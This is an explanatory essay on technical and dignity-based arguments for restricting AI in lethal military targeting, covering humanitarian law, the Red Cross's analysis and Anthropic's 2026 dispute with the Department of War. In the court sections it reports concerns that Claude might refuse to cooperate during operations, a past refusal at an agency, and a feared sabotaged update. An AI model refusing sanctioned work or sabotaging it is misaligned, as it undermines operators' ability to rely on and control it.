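# Technical and moral grounds for restricting AI in lethal military decisions

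## What the two kinds of argument are

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Navies already rely on a few such systems to shoot down incoming missiles, and armed forces are building autonomous functions into more of their equipment. Governments, soldiers, campaigners and philosophers disagree about whether to restrict these weapons. People who favour restriction give two grounds, and many hold both. The technical ground is the claim that present systems, tests and rules do not make the lethal use of artificial intelligence (AI) reliable or lawful enough. The moral ground is the claim that leaving a lethal decision to a machine is wrong however well the machine performs.

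States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively harmful or indiscriminate effects. In November 2026 they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on these weapons, but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

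### From finding a target to attacking it

Suppose a commander has to stop enemy armoured carriers from reaching a bridge. Buses and tractors also use the road to the bridge, which runs through a village and past a clinic. The commander has a loitering munition overhead, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it dives on a target. Before the munition attacks, a person or a machine has to find a vehicle on the road, identify it as an enemy carrier, and select it as the target now, rather than wait for another or hold fire. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to uphold the law of war, divides the sequence similarly. It puts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking under "select" and the use of force under "attack", and treats these two as a weapon's critical functions.

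AI can be used at any of these steps. It might analyze the video from the munition, mark a carrier and recommend a strike, which an officer then approves or refuses. Software that recommends targets or actions to a human who makes the formal decision is called a decision-support system. The decision may be only formal, since an officer with five seconds and no other information may approve a strike without much judgment. The munition is autonomous if the commander switches it on and it does everything else, but not if an officer picks the target and steers it by remote control, even from far away.

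Engineers often classify these arrangements by the human's place in a loop. According to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), an in-the-loop system will not work without a human action, an on-the-loop system makes some decisions while a human can always intervene, and an out-of-the-loop system selects and engages targets on its own. The borders between these categories are not sharp. *Warfare* classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector as out of the loop, even though a commander can switch it off, because once activated the gun both selects and engages targets, and a human supervisor could hardly keep up with it.

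A commander who uses an autonomous weapon gives up knowledge of the particular attack. The ICRC explains that a person using a remotely controlled weapon chooses a specific armoured vehicle, at the corner of a specific street, at a specific moment. A person using an autonomous weapon supplies a technical description of the target (a "signature"), an area and a length of time, but does not know which vehicle the weapon will strike, or exactly where or when. A weapon can work this way without AI. A soldier who buries a landmine also does not know who will set it off, and the US Defense Department's law of war manual, which the ICRC cites, allows that mines may count as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

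Definitions have mostly converged on this functional idea. Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), written for the UN Human Rights Council, already defined the category as weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, added that a weapon still qualifies when a human operator has set the parameters of the target, so the munition would still count even though the commander told it to look for carriers on this road. In September 2026 the 128 states party to the CCW agreed a non-binding text by consensus, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. As quoted in *ΟΗΕ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, the text covers one or more weapons that can identify, select and engage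 a target with force without human intervention. None of these definitions covers how well the machine performs, so they leave the dispute between the technical and the moral ground open.

### What the law requires on the road

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war and already applies to autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) lists the three duties that matter most here: distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate civilian harm, and taking feasible precautions.

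Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. On the road to the bridge, it permits a strike on the carrier and forbids one on the bus. It also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so a lawful target can become unlawful within a minute if the crew climbs out with its hands up. Rosert and Sauer explain in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that a weapon counts as indiscriminate if nobody can aim it at a specific military object or confine its effects to one.

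The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, relays a distinction between an "easy" and a "hard" version of the proportionality problem. If the carrier halts beside the clinic, the easy version is to work out which warhead and angle of attack would hurt the fewest patients, which software could conceivably do. The hard version is to decide whether stopping one carrier justifies any strike beside a clinic, which requires weighing military advantage against civilian harm, though the two are unlike things.

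Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to protect civilians. Here they might include checking the vehicle a second time or waiting until it has driven clear of the clinic.

Two more terms belong to the ethical side of the debate. If the munition hits the bus, and the commander, the programmers and the manufacturer each had good reason to expect that it would not, there may be a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused a wrongful death and nobody can fairly be held responsible. The remedy is usually called meaningful human control, which means enough human understanding, judgement and power to intervene for an attack to count as a human decision. A commander has a good deal of this control if they know what the munition will identify as a carrier, have judged this road at this hour, and can call off the attack. People still disagree about how much control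 is enough.

### The Red Cross's division

In August 2017 the ICRC brought independent experts together for two days to discuss the ethics of these weapons, and it published its own conclusions the following April. The ICRC sorted the ethical arguments against autonomous weapons into "objections based on the limits of technology" and objections "independent of technological capability". The limits in question are failures to stay within the law and ethical norms, such as mistaking the bus for a carrier. Under the technology-independent heading the ICRC listed three concerns:

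- Taking human agency out of decisions to kill leads to a responsibility gap.
- Killing by machine undermines the dignity of the combatants it targets and of the civilians it puts at risk.
- Greater distance from the battlefield, physical and psychological, makes violence easier or less controlled.

The ICRC suggested that the technology-independent objections "may be the most interesting for current policy debates", because the path of technology is hard to predict. The reasoning is presumably that a treaty takes years to negotiate, and the states that sign it want it to last. If they justify it by saying that munitions cannot tell buses from carriers, they are predicting that engineers will not solve this problem in the meantime. An objection that does not depend on capability needs no such prediction. This is a reason for policymakers to consider the technology-independent objections,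 but it does not show that those objections are correct.

Objections based on the limits of technology vary by place as well as over time. In The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker contrasts a weapon that targets individual combatants in a crowded city with one that defends a ship against attacking aircraft. It is much easier to imagine the ship's weapon staying within the law. The village road falls between these two cases, and is more like the ship's at night, when no buses are running.

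Sharkey divides the arguments differently from the ICRC, using three categories: what the weapons can do, what they should do, and what their spread would mean for global security and the likelihood of war. The ICRC's worry that violence will become easier seems to fit best in the third. It depends on predictions about how governments will behave, not on the weapons performing poorly, and it might even grow as they improve. The responsibility gap is also hard to place. The ICRC treats it as independent of technology, but Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, thinks it may be contingent, because societies already tolerate such gaps in other technologies once the risk is acceptably low.

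The technical ground is also somewhat wider than the ICRC's "limits of technology". It includes cases where a munition performs very well but hasn't been properly tested, or where no rules establish who is responsible for its mistakes. These shortcomings could also be fixed, though by lawyers and testers rather than engineers.

### Two contrasts that people run together

A contingent objection would disappear if certain facts changed, such as error rates or the law. A non-contingent objection remains whatever the technology can do, but it is not necessarily decisive. Some objections give what philosophers call a "pro tanto reason", which always counts but which stronger reasons can outweigh. Others are absolute, so no benefit can make the act permissible.

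Some defenders of the argument that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons give it this pro tanto form. They hold that however accurate the machine becomes, there is still a reason not to use it. Yet they do not ask for an absolute prohibition, and they accept that machines could be the better choice overall if they made far fewer moral and practical mistakes than soldiers. They apply the point to landmines. Unlike an ordinary mine, one that could tell a soldier from a farmer would be choosing whom to kill, and doing so without the right reasons. That counts against using it, while the farmers it would spare count in its favour. Part of the confusion here is verbal, since people can call an objection "contingent" merely because enough good on the other side would outweigh it. In that loose sense, an objection could be contingent even if no engineer could ever remove it.

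Peter Asaro, an early academic advocate of a ban, takes a stricter position. In a passage that Lim quotes, he holds that a human must review any use of lethal force by an automated process "even if measurably better than human performance". Lim reads this as a rejection of truly autonomous lethal weapons, however well they perform. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* calls a related view "Prohibitionism". On this view, using the weapons without meaningful human control violates human dignity, so it is morally prohibited, and therefore it should be illegal. Each of these two inferences needs its own defense. For example, someone could accept that using the weapons violates human dignity and still think that saving a great many lives would justify it.

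An absolute objection can also be temporary. If a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, one can argue, without weighing its benefits, that it is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. But Rosert and Sauer point out that this argument may not hold permanently, because it makes the weapon acceptable once it can draw that distinction.

| | Stronger reasons can outweigh it | Absolute |
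|---|---|---|
| **Contingent** | Engineers have hardly tested the munition in fog. More testing would remove the worry, and an urgent threat to the bridge might justify accepting it. | The munition cannot tell a bus from a carrier, so any use on this road is unlawful. The objection lapses once it can. |
| **Non-contingent** | The munition cannot kill for the right reasons. This always counts against it, but a large saving of lives could count for more. | No machine may start a lethal attack without human review, however good its record (Asaro, as Lim reads him). |

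Someone in the top right cell would forbid every use today but might permit many in ten years. Someone in the bottom left cell might permit some uses today but would continue to regret them. A person can also consistently judge the weapons favourably and still be uneasy about them. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) argues that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, then defends the intuition that something about it is still ethically problematic.

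### The equal-performance test

An objection belongs in the top or the bottom row depending on whether it would remain if the machine did at least as well as a competent human soldier. This is the equal-performance test. The standard comes from the legal debate, where Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whom Lim quotes, require autonomous weapons to follow the rules of distinction and proportionality at least as well as "a competent and conscientious human soldier" would. Lim observes that nobody proposes to deploy weapons that fail the legal requirements, and that the interesting question is what to do about weapons that meet them.

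Christof Heyns raised a similar question in a 2013 report to the UN, which considered "whether it is not inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill and when (quoted in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). In later work, which Sharkey summarises, he answered that it would not be enough for machines to match or exceed human compliance with the law. He argued that they would still make some errors for which no person could be held accountable, and that their choice of targets would be arbitrary without human deliberation.

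If a munition confused buses with carriers no more often than a good gunner does, and held back near the clinic whenever a sensible officer would, the objection from distinction would no longer apply, but the objection that no person decided to kill this particular crew would remain. The ICRC argues the same way. It doubts that anyone could program a weapon to recognise enemy combatants, then supposes for the sake of argument that someone has. It replies that the weapon would attack whenever the signature matched, whereas a human who saw the same signature could still decide not to.

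The test's weakness is that "well" can mean different things. If a good soldier's performance includes mercy, or acting from the right motives, then a machine without them has not equalled the soldier, and to suppose that it has is to assume much of what is in dispute. Sharkey thinks that real compliance with humanitarian law would require machines to become moral agents with empathic concern for people, and she questions whether that will ever be possible. On her view, the test describes a machine that may never exist. The test is clearest when performance means outcomes that an observer could count, such as civilians hit and surrenders honoured. An objection that passes does not depend on poor performance in that sense, but it may still be a bad argument.

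### Four senses of "stronger"

People who compare the two grounds often say that one is stronger, which can mean at least four things. Weight is how much an objection counts against competing reasons, such as the lives a more accurate weapon might save. Durability is how long the objection will last as technology and law change. Security of premises is how confident we can be that its assumptions are true. Practical force is how well it persuades governments and how readily officials can turn it into rules.

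An argument can be strong in one of these senses but not in another, and writers on the subject do not always keep them separate. *Non conscious on conscious violence*, an essay hosted by Closer To Truth, calls the dignity argument one of the strongest objections because it would hold even if the weapons had good consequences, and adds that arguments about targeting may weaken as technology improves. That is a claim about durability, and a durable objection may still carry little weight. Rosert and Sauer separate the two more carefully, calling the dignity case "stronger" in normative terms and, as a distinct benefit, "more durable" for a campaign. Lim agrees that dignity arguments do not depend on the state of technology but contends that they fail anyway, in effect accepting that they are durable while denying that their premises are secure.

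Practical force is perhaps the hardest of the four to predict from theory alone. The ICRC noted in 2018 that many states were more comfortable discussing legal compliance than ethics, which seems to favour the technical ground. But when states agreed their text in September 2026, objections from Russia, the United States and others led them to cut language from both grounds. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped its references to ethical considerations, predictability and reliability.

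## The case that AI is not yet reliable or regulated enough

The technical case for restrictions rests mainly on predictability and reliability, which negotiators cut from the September text. Everyone in the debate accepts that a commander may attack only with good reason to expect that the attack will stay within the law. Supporters of restrictions argue that in most places where people fight, no current system gives a commander good enough reason to expect this when it chooses targets by itself, so the commander should not let it choose. They accept exceptions wherever the expectation is well founded, as it may be at sea.

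Humanitarian law binds people, not munitions, so the legal question is whether the commander at the bridge can lawfully rely on the munition to do what the law requires of an attacker. The commander can do some of this before launch, for example by choosing an hour when no buses run, but has to rely on the software to handle anything that changes afterward.

### What the software would have to recognise

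Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist (not the Sharkey whose three categories appear above), argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that robots lacked three things they would need to tell combatants from civilians: good enough sensors and vision processing, a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and a common-sense understanding of what is happening on a battlefield. The first point is the most dated, because neural networks were just beginning to transform image recognition when he wrote, and software now labels vehicles far better. Better image recognition does not solve the other two problems.

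The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the relevant rules, defines a civilian roughly as anyone who is not a combatant. Software has to rely on visible signs, such as a uniform, a rifle or a military vehicle, because a programmer cannot train it to detect the absence of a legal status. These signs are unreliable, since many fighters wear no uniform and farmers in some countries carry rifles. The Protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A munition could hold fire below some level of confidence, but somebody has to choose that level, and the Protocol does not specify one.

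Surrender and injury are even harder to recognize. Under the Protocol, an enemy must clearly express an intention to surrender, and both the surrendering and the wounded lose their protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. From the air, a wounded man crawling towards a ditch looks much like an unhurt man crawling into a firing position. Programmers could give the munition a fixed list of surrender signals, such as raised hands or a white cloth. But it would then fail to recognize the surrender of a crew that had no cloth and could not raise their hands, and an enemy who learned the list could fake a surrender to get past it.

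Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in fighting and regain it afterwards. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) defines direct participation as an act that is likely to cause sufficient harm, would cause it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A driver who brings ammunition to a firing position at the front takes a direct part, while one who takes ammunition from a factory to a port does not. A farmer who uses his tractor to haul shells to the enemy's guns is a lawful target while he does so. If that was a single errand, he is a protected civilian the next morning, when he drives the same tractor down the same road to his field. Nobody can tell which he is from camera footage without also knowing the load, the destination and the purpose.

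*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes a mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably understand that she is afraid and the children are playing, whereas a machine might register only someone running towards it and two armed figures. The example has lost some of its force, since a current model that handles images and text might well describe the scene correctly. Only testing can show how often it would do so in dust and smoke, within a few seconds, and when people are trying to deceive it.

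Human Rights Watch extended the argument to policing in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). Police may use lethal force only as a last resort, so an officer often has to talk to someone before deciding whether force is necessary. Human Rights Watch doubts that an autonomous weapon could read the subtle cues in such an encounter or calm the person down. Better recognition would help with the cues, but it would not enable a loitering munition to persuade someone to put down a rifle.

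### Weighing harm against advantage

Noel Sharkey also introduced the distinction between the easy and hard versions of the proportionality problem. Armed forces already use software to estimate how many civilians a given warhead is likely to hurt, so the harm side of the comparison can be at least partly calculated.

The military advantage of destroying a target depends on the plan of battle, which can change while a munition is in the air. For example, if engineers have just blown up the bridge that enemy personnel carriers needed to cross, the carriers are stuck and destroying one gains little. The commander knows this, but the munition's software can take it into account only if someone sends it the information and someone foresaw that bridges matter.

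Software that judges proportionality would be hard to train even if every relevant fact were available. Training it would take many past attacks, each labelled by whether the civilian harm was excessive. Experienced officers and lawyers disagree about such labels, and the usual legal standard is only what a reasonable person in the commander's position would have concluded. By contrast, when software identifies a target as a carrier, anyone can check the answer by inspecting the wreck afterwards.

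One reply is to leave the judgement with the commander, who could decide before launch that a single carrier does not justify any strike within 300 metres of the clinic. The munition would then only have to measure a distance. This works as long as the commander's assumptions hold. If villagers take shelter under the trees on the far side of the road, the rule is out of date, and perhaps nobody is watching. So the legal argument is stronger the more can change between launch and attack, and strongest when a weapon searches for hours among people.

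### Anthropic's refusal

For years, most people who made this argument were critics of the weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic, a company that sells AI to the US military, made the same argument about its own product, Claude. Claude is a large language model, which is software that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions or carry out tasks.

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Claude's developer, Anthropic, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass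 surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He conceded that partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine are vital to the defence of democracy, and that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defence. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on making the systems more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted. The offer suggests that he did not think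 it wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill.

Amodei also wrote that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied upon to show the critical judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they need "don't exist today". Because this objection is partly about institutions, a better model alone would not resolve it.

Amodei objects to mass domestic surveillance for a different reason. He called it incompatible with democratic values and worried that AI would do it too well, by assembling scattered and individually harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life. Better performance would make this objection stronger. He thinks some surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up, so new law should forbid it. New guardrails for the weapons, by contrast, would help make their use acceptable.

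Anthropic raised both technical and moral objections in the negotiations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told the Department by email that Claude's training and testing showed it was unsafe for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In surveillance, it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic also argued that giving up limits it considered essential would contradict its founding purpose and values. In an essay that January, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on both uses to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". More accurate weapons would not remove this last concern, since a government that wanted to abuse its power would prefer weapons that worked. But the concern is about who commands the weapons, and it does not imply that a machine's decision to kill is wrong in itself.

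Amodei's judgement deserves some weight because Anthropic knows its models' failures better than most outsiders do, and it risked losing a large customer by speaking. But his public statement gave no error rates, and an AI company benefits from a reputation for caution. His claim also covers only frontier models, so it doesn't settle whether a simpler system built only to shoot down missiles is reliable enough.

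Anthropic refused to let Claude choose targets on its own, but its terms allowed Claude to support intelligence analysis and operational planning. A model that would mistake a bus for a personnel carrier when choosing its own targets could make the same mistake when recommending a target to an officer. Allowing recommendations while refusing autonomous targeting makes sense only if the officer has the time and information to catch the error.

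### The Department's reply

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered on 9 January that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats as undisputed, he praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto. He then gave Anthropic three days to agree. On this account, the two sides disagreed over who should decide whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets, and Hegseth did not claim that it was.

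The Department's case was partly constitutional. Hegseth wrote on 27 February that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, objected to terms that would bind the Department more tightly than the law does. The Department also had operational objections. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also warned that the company could disable or alter the model during a military operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for forces that depend on its product.

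The constitutional point is hard to dismiss, because few people would want software companies to write the rules of war, and a company that can restrict an army for good reasons could also do it for bad ones. But "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. The Department's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it is a policy that the Department can revise. A promise to stay within the law would not provide the guardrails that Amodei says are missing.

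The fear that Anthropic could interfere during an operation looks weaker on the facts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has it, and cannot see what the Department asks it. The restrictions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government later dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update.

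Under Hegseth's order, a rival laboratory that wanted a contract would face the same clause. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks were collapsing. OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that reached the press. His opinion is poor evidence of what the layer would do, because he was a competitor writing during a difficult week for his company.

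### Where the courts have left it

On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei said this label was reserved for US adversaries and had never before been applied to an American company. Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth had relied on two statutes.

Anthropic largely won the first case. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

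Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority did not think a hostile motive was necessary, because what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent.

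The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during active operations and that lives might be lost. Steptoe lists two pieces of evidence for this: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would breach its terms. The first is weak if, as seems likely, it refers to the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also examined. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

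On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) judged that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, based on its record. The California injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force and lets the Department keep Claude out of its contracts (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

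Neither ruling settles whether a frontier model could lawfully select targets, but the litigation revealed an ambiguity in the technical argument for restriction. At the hearing in May, two judges cited AI's unreliability against Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one calling the model "unpredictable" and the other calling it "a fundamental black box". Amodei worried that an unreliable model might kill the wrong people, while the judges worried that it might not do what the government wanted. Reducing the first risk can increase the second. A munition that refused every doubtful strike would be safer for civilians but less dependable for an officer who needed it to hold a position.

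### The machine and the rules around it

People who say AI is "not ready" for lethal decisions may mean any of four shortcomings, and each would take different changes to fix.

| Shortcoming | On the village road | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The software takes a crew's raised hands for a threat. | Better sensors and models |
| Testing | Nobody has measured how often it does this at dusk or in rain. | Realistic trials and an agreed pass mark |
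| Law | No rule fixes an acceptable error rate or says who answers for the bus. | Legislation, a treaty or military regulations |
| Oversight | The officer cannot tell why the munition chose this vehicle, or cannot stop it in time. | A usable abort control, training and enough staff |

Fixing one problem does not fix the others. A commander has no good reason to rely on an untested munition, even a superb one, because the commander cannot know that it is superb. Excellent rules cannot improve a poor munition; they can only prevent its use, which may be their purpose.

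The testing row is perhaps the easiest to misjudge, because some testing already happens. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department and outside cloud providers test a new Claude model before the Department uses it. They run the model on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's. That is a sensible way to approve an analyst's assistant, but a weapon would also need a standard for how often it may strike the wrong vehicle, and trials in which people try to fool it.

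In the Anthropic dispute, a private contract was a poor substitute for a public rule because the company could neither enforce its terms nor see whether the Department kept them. A binding public limit on fully autonomous weapons would have given Anthropic less reason to insist on its clause, and the Department could not have complained that a vendor held a veto. The remaining disagreement would have been about the model's reliability. Conversely, Amodei's complaint about guardrails would stand even if engineers made Claude reliable.

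The designation may also make the gap harder to fill. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials told the appeals court that companies cannot keep promises about safe development if they are penalized for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes. This is a prediction by people who want the ruling overturned, but a company that wants military contracts does now have a reason to keep its doubts about reliability out of its terms.

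### An argument that says "not yet"

The technical ground for restriction requires people to agree only that soldiers should not kill civilians by mistake. Almost everyone does, including those who think dignity is a muddled idea. This ground is open to evidence, so two people who disagree about a weapon can in principle agree on a trial that would change one of their minds. Soldiers also have a self-interested reason to accept it, because a weapon that confuses vehicles may attack friendly ones.

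The events of 2026 suggest that this appeal is limited. Hegseth could call the concern understandable and still treat the restriction as an attempt to seize control of his forces. Armed forces that would accept an argument about reliability from their own testers may well reject it when an outsider writes it into a contract. The argument also does not settle who should judge the evidence or how many errors are too many.

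The main complaint against the technical ground is that it supports only a temporary restriction, while many advocates want a permanent one. Rosert and Sauer's worry about permanence applies here, since each improvement in the machine or the rules removes part of the case. Amodei's offer of joint research is in effect an offer to help remove his own objection. This impermanence is a serious defect for a campaigner who wants a lasting ban, but a reason to prefer this ground for someone who thinks that accurate autonomous weapons might one day spare civilians.

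A restriction based on AI not yet being reliable or regulated enough could still last a long time. It would probably end in some places before others, and at sea well before in villages. For hard proportionality judgments, where competent people disagree about the right answer, nobody has said what test result would show that a machine was ready.

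## The case from human dignity

Suppose the munition over the village road performs at least as well as a competent human soldier. It destroys an enemy carrier and kills the three soldiers inside, all lawful targets. People who object on grounds of human dignity think the commander has still wronged those soldiers, because nobody decided that they in particular should die. Dignity here means a worth that everyone has simply as a person and cannot lose.

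Versions of the argument differ, but most of them need these four steps:

1. Anyone who kills a person, even lawfully in war, must in some way recognize the victim as a person.
2. A machine cannot do this.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, no human does it either.
4. So the killing wrongs the victim, even if a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

### Why killing might require recognition

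Sparrow defends the requirement of recognition in *Robots and Respect*. He takes it from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that the limits on fighting are absolute, whatever the consequences. Nagel held that people must aim whatever they intentionally do to another person "at him as a subject". On this view, a gunner who fires on an enemy carrier can respect its crew even while killing them, because the gunner is responding to the fact that they are fighting. A gunner who shells the crew's home town to break their morale cannot respect the townspeople, because the attack uses them as a means. Sparrow infers that the requirement of distinction does more than keep casualties down, since a soldier who asks whether someone has a right not to be attacked is already treating them as a person.

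*(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?* (Saxton 2016) quotes Heyns, the UN rapporteur, who called a machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality" and therefore unable to fathom what killing a human being means. On an ICRC blog, the philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop quotes his view that "death by algorithm" treats people as "pests or objects". In a 2017 article summarised by Amanda Sharkey, Heyns wrote that victims lose any chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity, and that the people in whose name an army fights give up the opportunity to act as moral persons.

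Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion in 2012 from the nature of law. As Sharkey explains, he argued that the rules of war, unlike those of chess, need interpretation, and that they presuppose a human who considers the evidence and the alternative readings before forming an opinion. He later wrote, in a passage quoted by Rosert and Sauer, that without a meaningful decision to use violence, the deaths are "meaningless and arbitrary". His model seems to be a trial, in which the defendant has a right to a judge who can see that a rule does not fit the case. But a human gunner does not give the crew of a carrier a hearing either, so the comparison supports at most a right to be judged by a human they never meet.

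The claim that no human recognizes the victim is the step in the argument that most needs defence. A rifle cannot recognize anyone, but the soldier who fires it can, so nobody concludes that its victims died unrecognized. The commander at the bridge chose the road, the hour and the kind of vehicle. If those choices amount to deciding to kill whoever is in an enemy carrier on that road that night, the argument fails in this case, regardless of what machines lack.

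### Weapons that are evil in themselves

Sparrow responds to this difficulty with two versions of his argument. In the bolder one, the weapon itself does the killing. When it launches an attack, he writes, "there is no one who decides" whether the target should live or die, and the absence of any human intention is disrespectful. He admits that this treats the robot as though it were the killer, which is odd if it is not a moral agent. He also points out that the more supporters of these weapons praise a machine's capacity for complex decisions, the harder it becomes for them to call it a mere tool that carries out the commander's intention. Still, he expects that some of the weapons now in development will have no agency at all, and the bolder version fails for these.

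As a fallback, Sparrow accepts that the commander kills the crew, using the munition as a means, but argues that this choice of means expresses disrespect. He thinks killing by robot is similar to mutilating an enemy's corpse, which causes the dead man no suffering but is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on custom and may change, though the duty to respect the dead is much less open to revision. On the strength of a survey, he believes most people feel that sending a machine to kill someone treats the victim like vermin, and an act that people widely understand in this way does express disrespect. It makes no difference that the same missile, fired from a helicopter by a human pilot, would have killed the crew in the same way, because people see contempt in the commander's choice to launch an autonomous weapon.

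This is what Sparrow means when he says that autonomous weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), his reply to two critics, rejects the usual definition of the category as weapons that can never satisfy distinction and proportionality. Even mines can satisfy these principles if an army fences off and marks a minefield around a base so that no civilian wanders in. And if the two principles were enough to explain what is wrong with such weapons, nobody would need a separate category. Sparrow also doubts that the category can be defined by the suffering a weapon causes, because ordinary weapons cause a great deal.

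It is strange to use a treaty to declare a weapon evil in itself, since such weapons are supposed to be evil whatever the law says. Sparrow calls this unsettling, but replies that people also argued for years before agreeing that chemical weapons were evil in themselves. He concludes that the claim's foundations are weaker than some critics of the weapons have maintained, but strong enough to justify a prohibition. He concedes more than it seems, because on the fallback version of the claim, the wrong depends on what people take the act to mean. The weapons are then evil "in themselves" only in a society that sees them that way.

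### The Holy See's position

The Holy See, the governing body of the Catholic Church, bases its objection on human nature rather than custom. Its position paper for the CCW's review conference of November 2026, quoted in Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, argues that machines "can make only calculations", whereas moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and "recognizing others as people". RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, a Spanish account, reports the further argument that obeying humanitarian law is indispensable but not sufficient, because a weapon that obeys it leaves open the prior question of whether anyone may delegate lethal force. On this reasoning, the objection would hold even if machines performed as well as humans.

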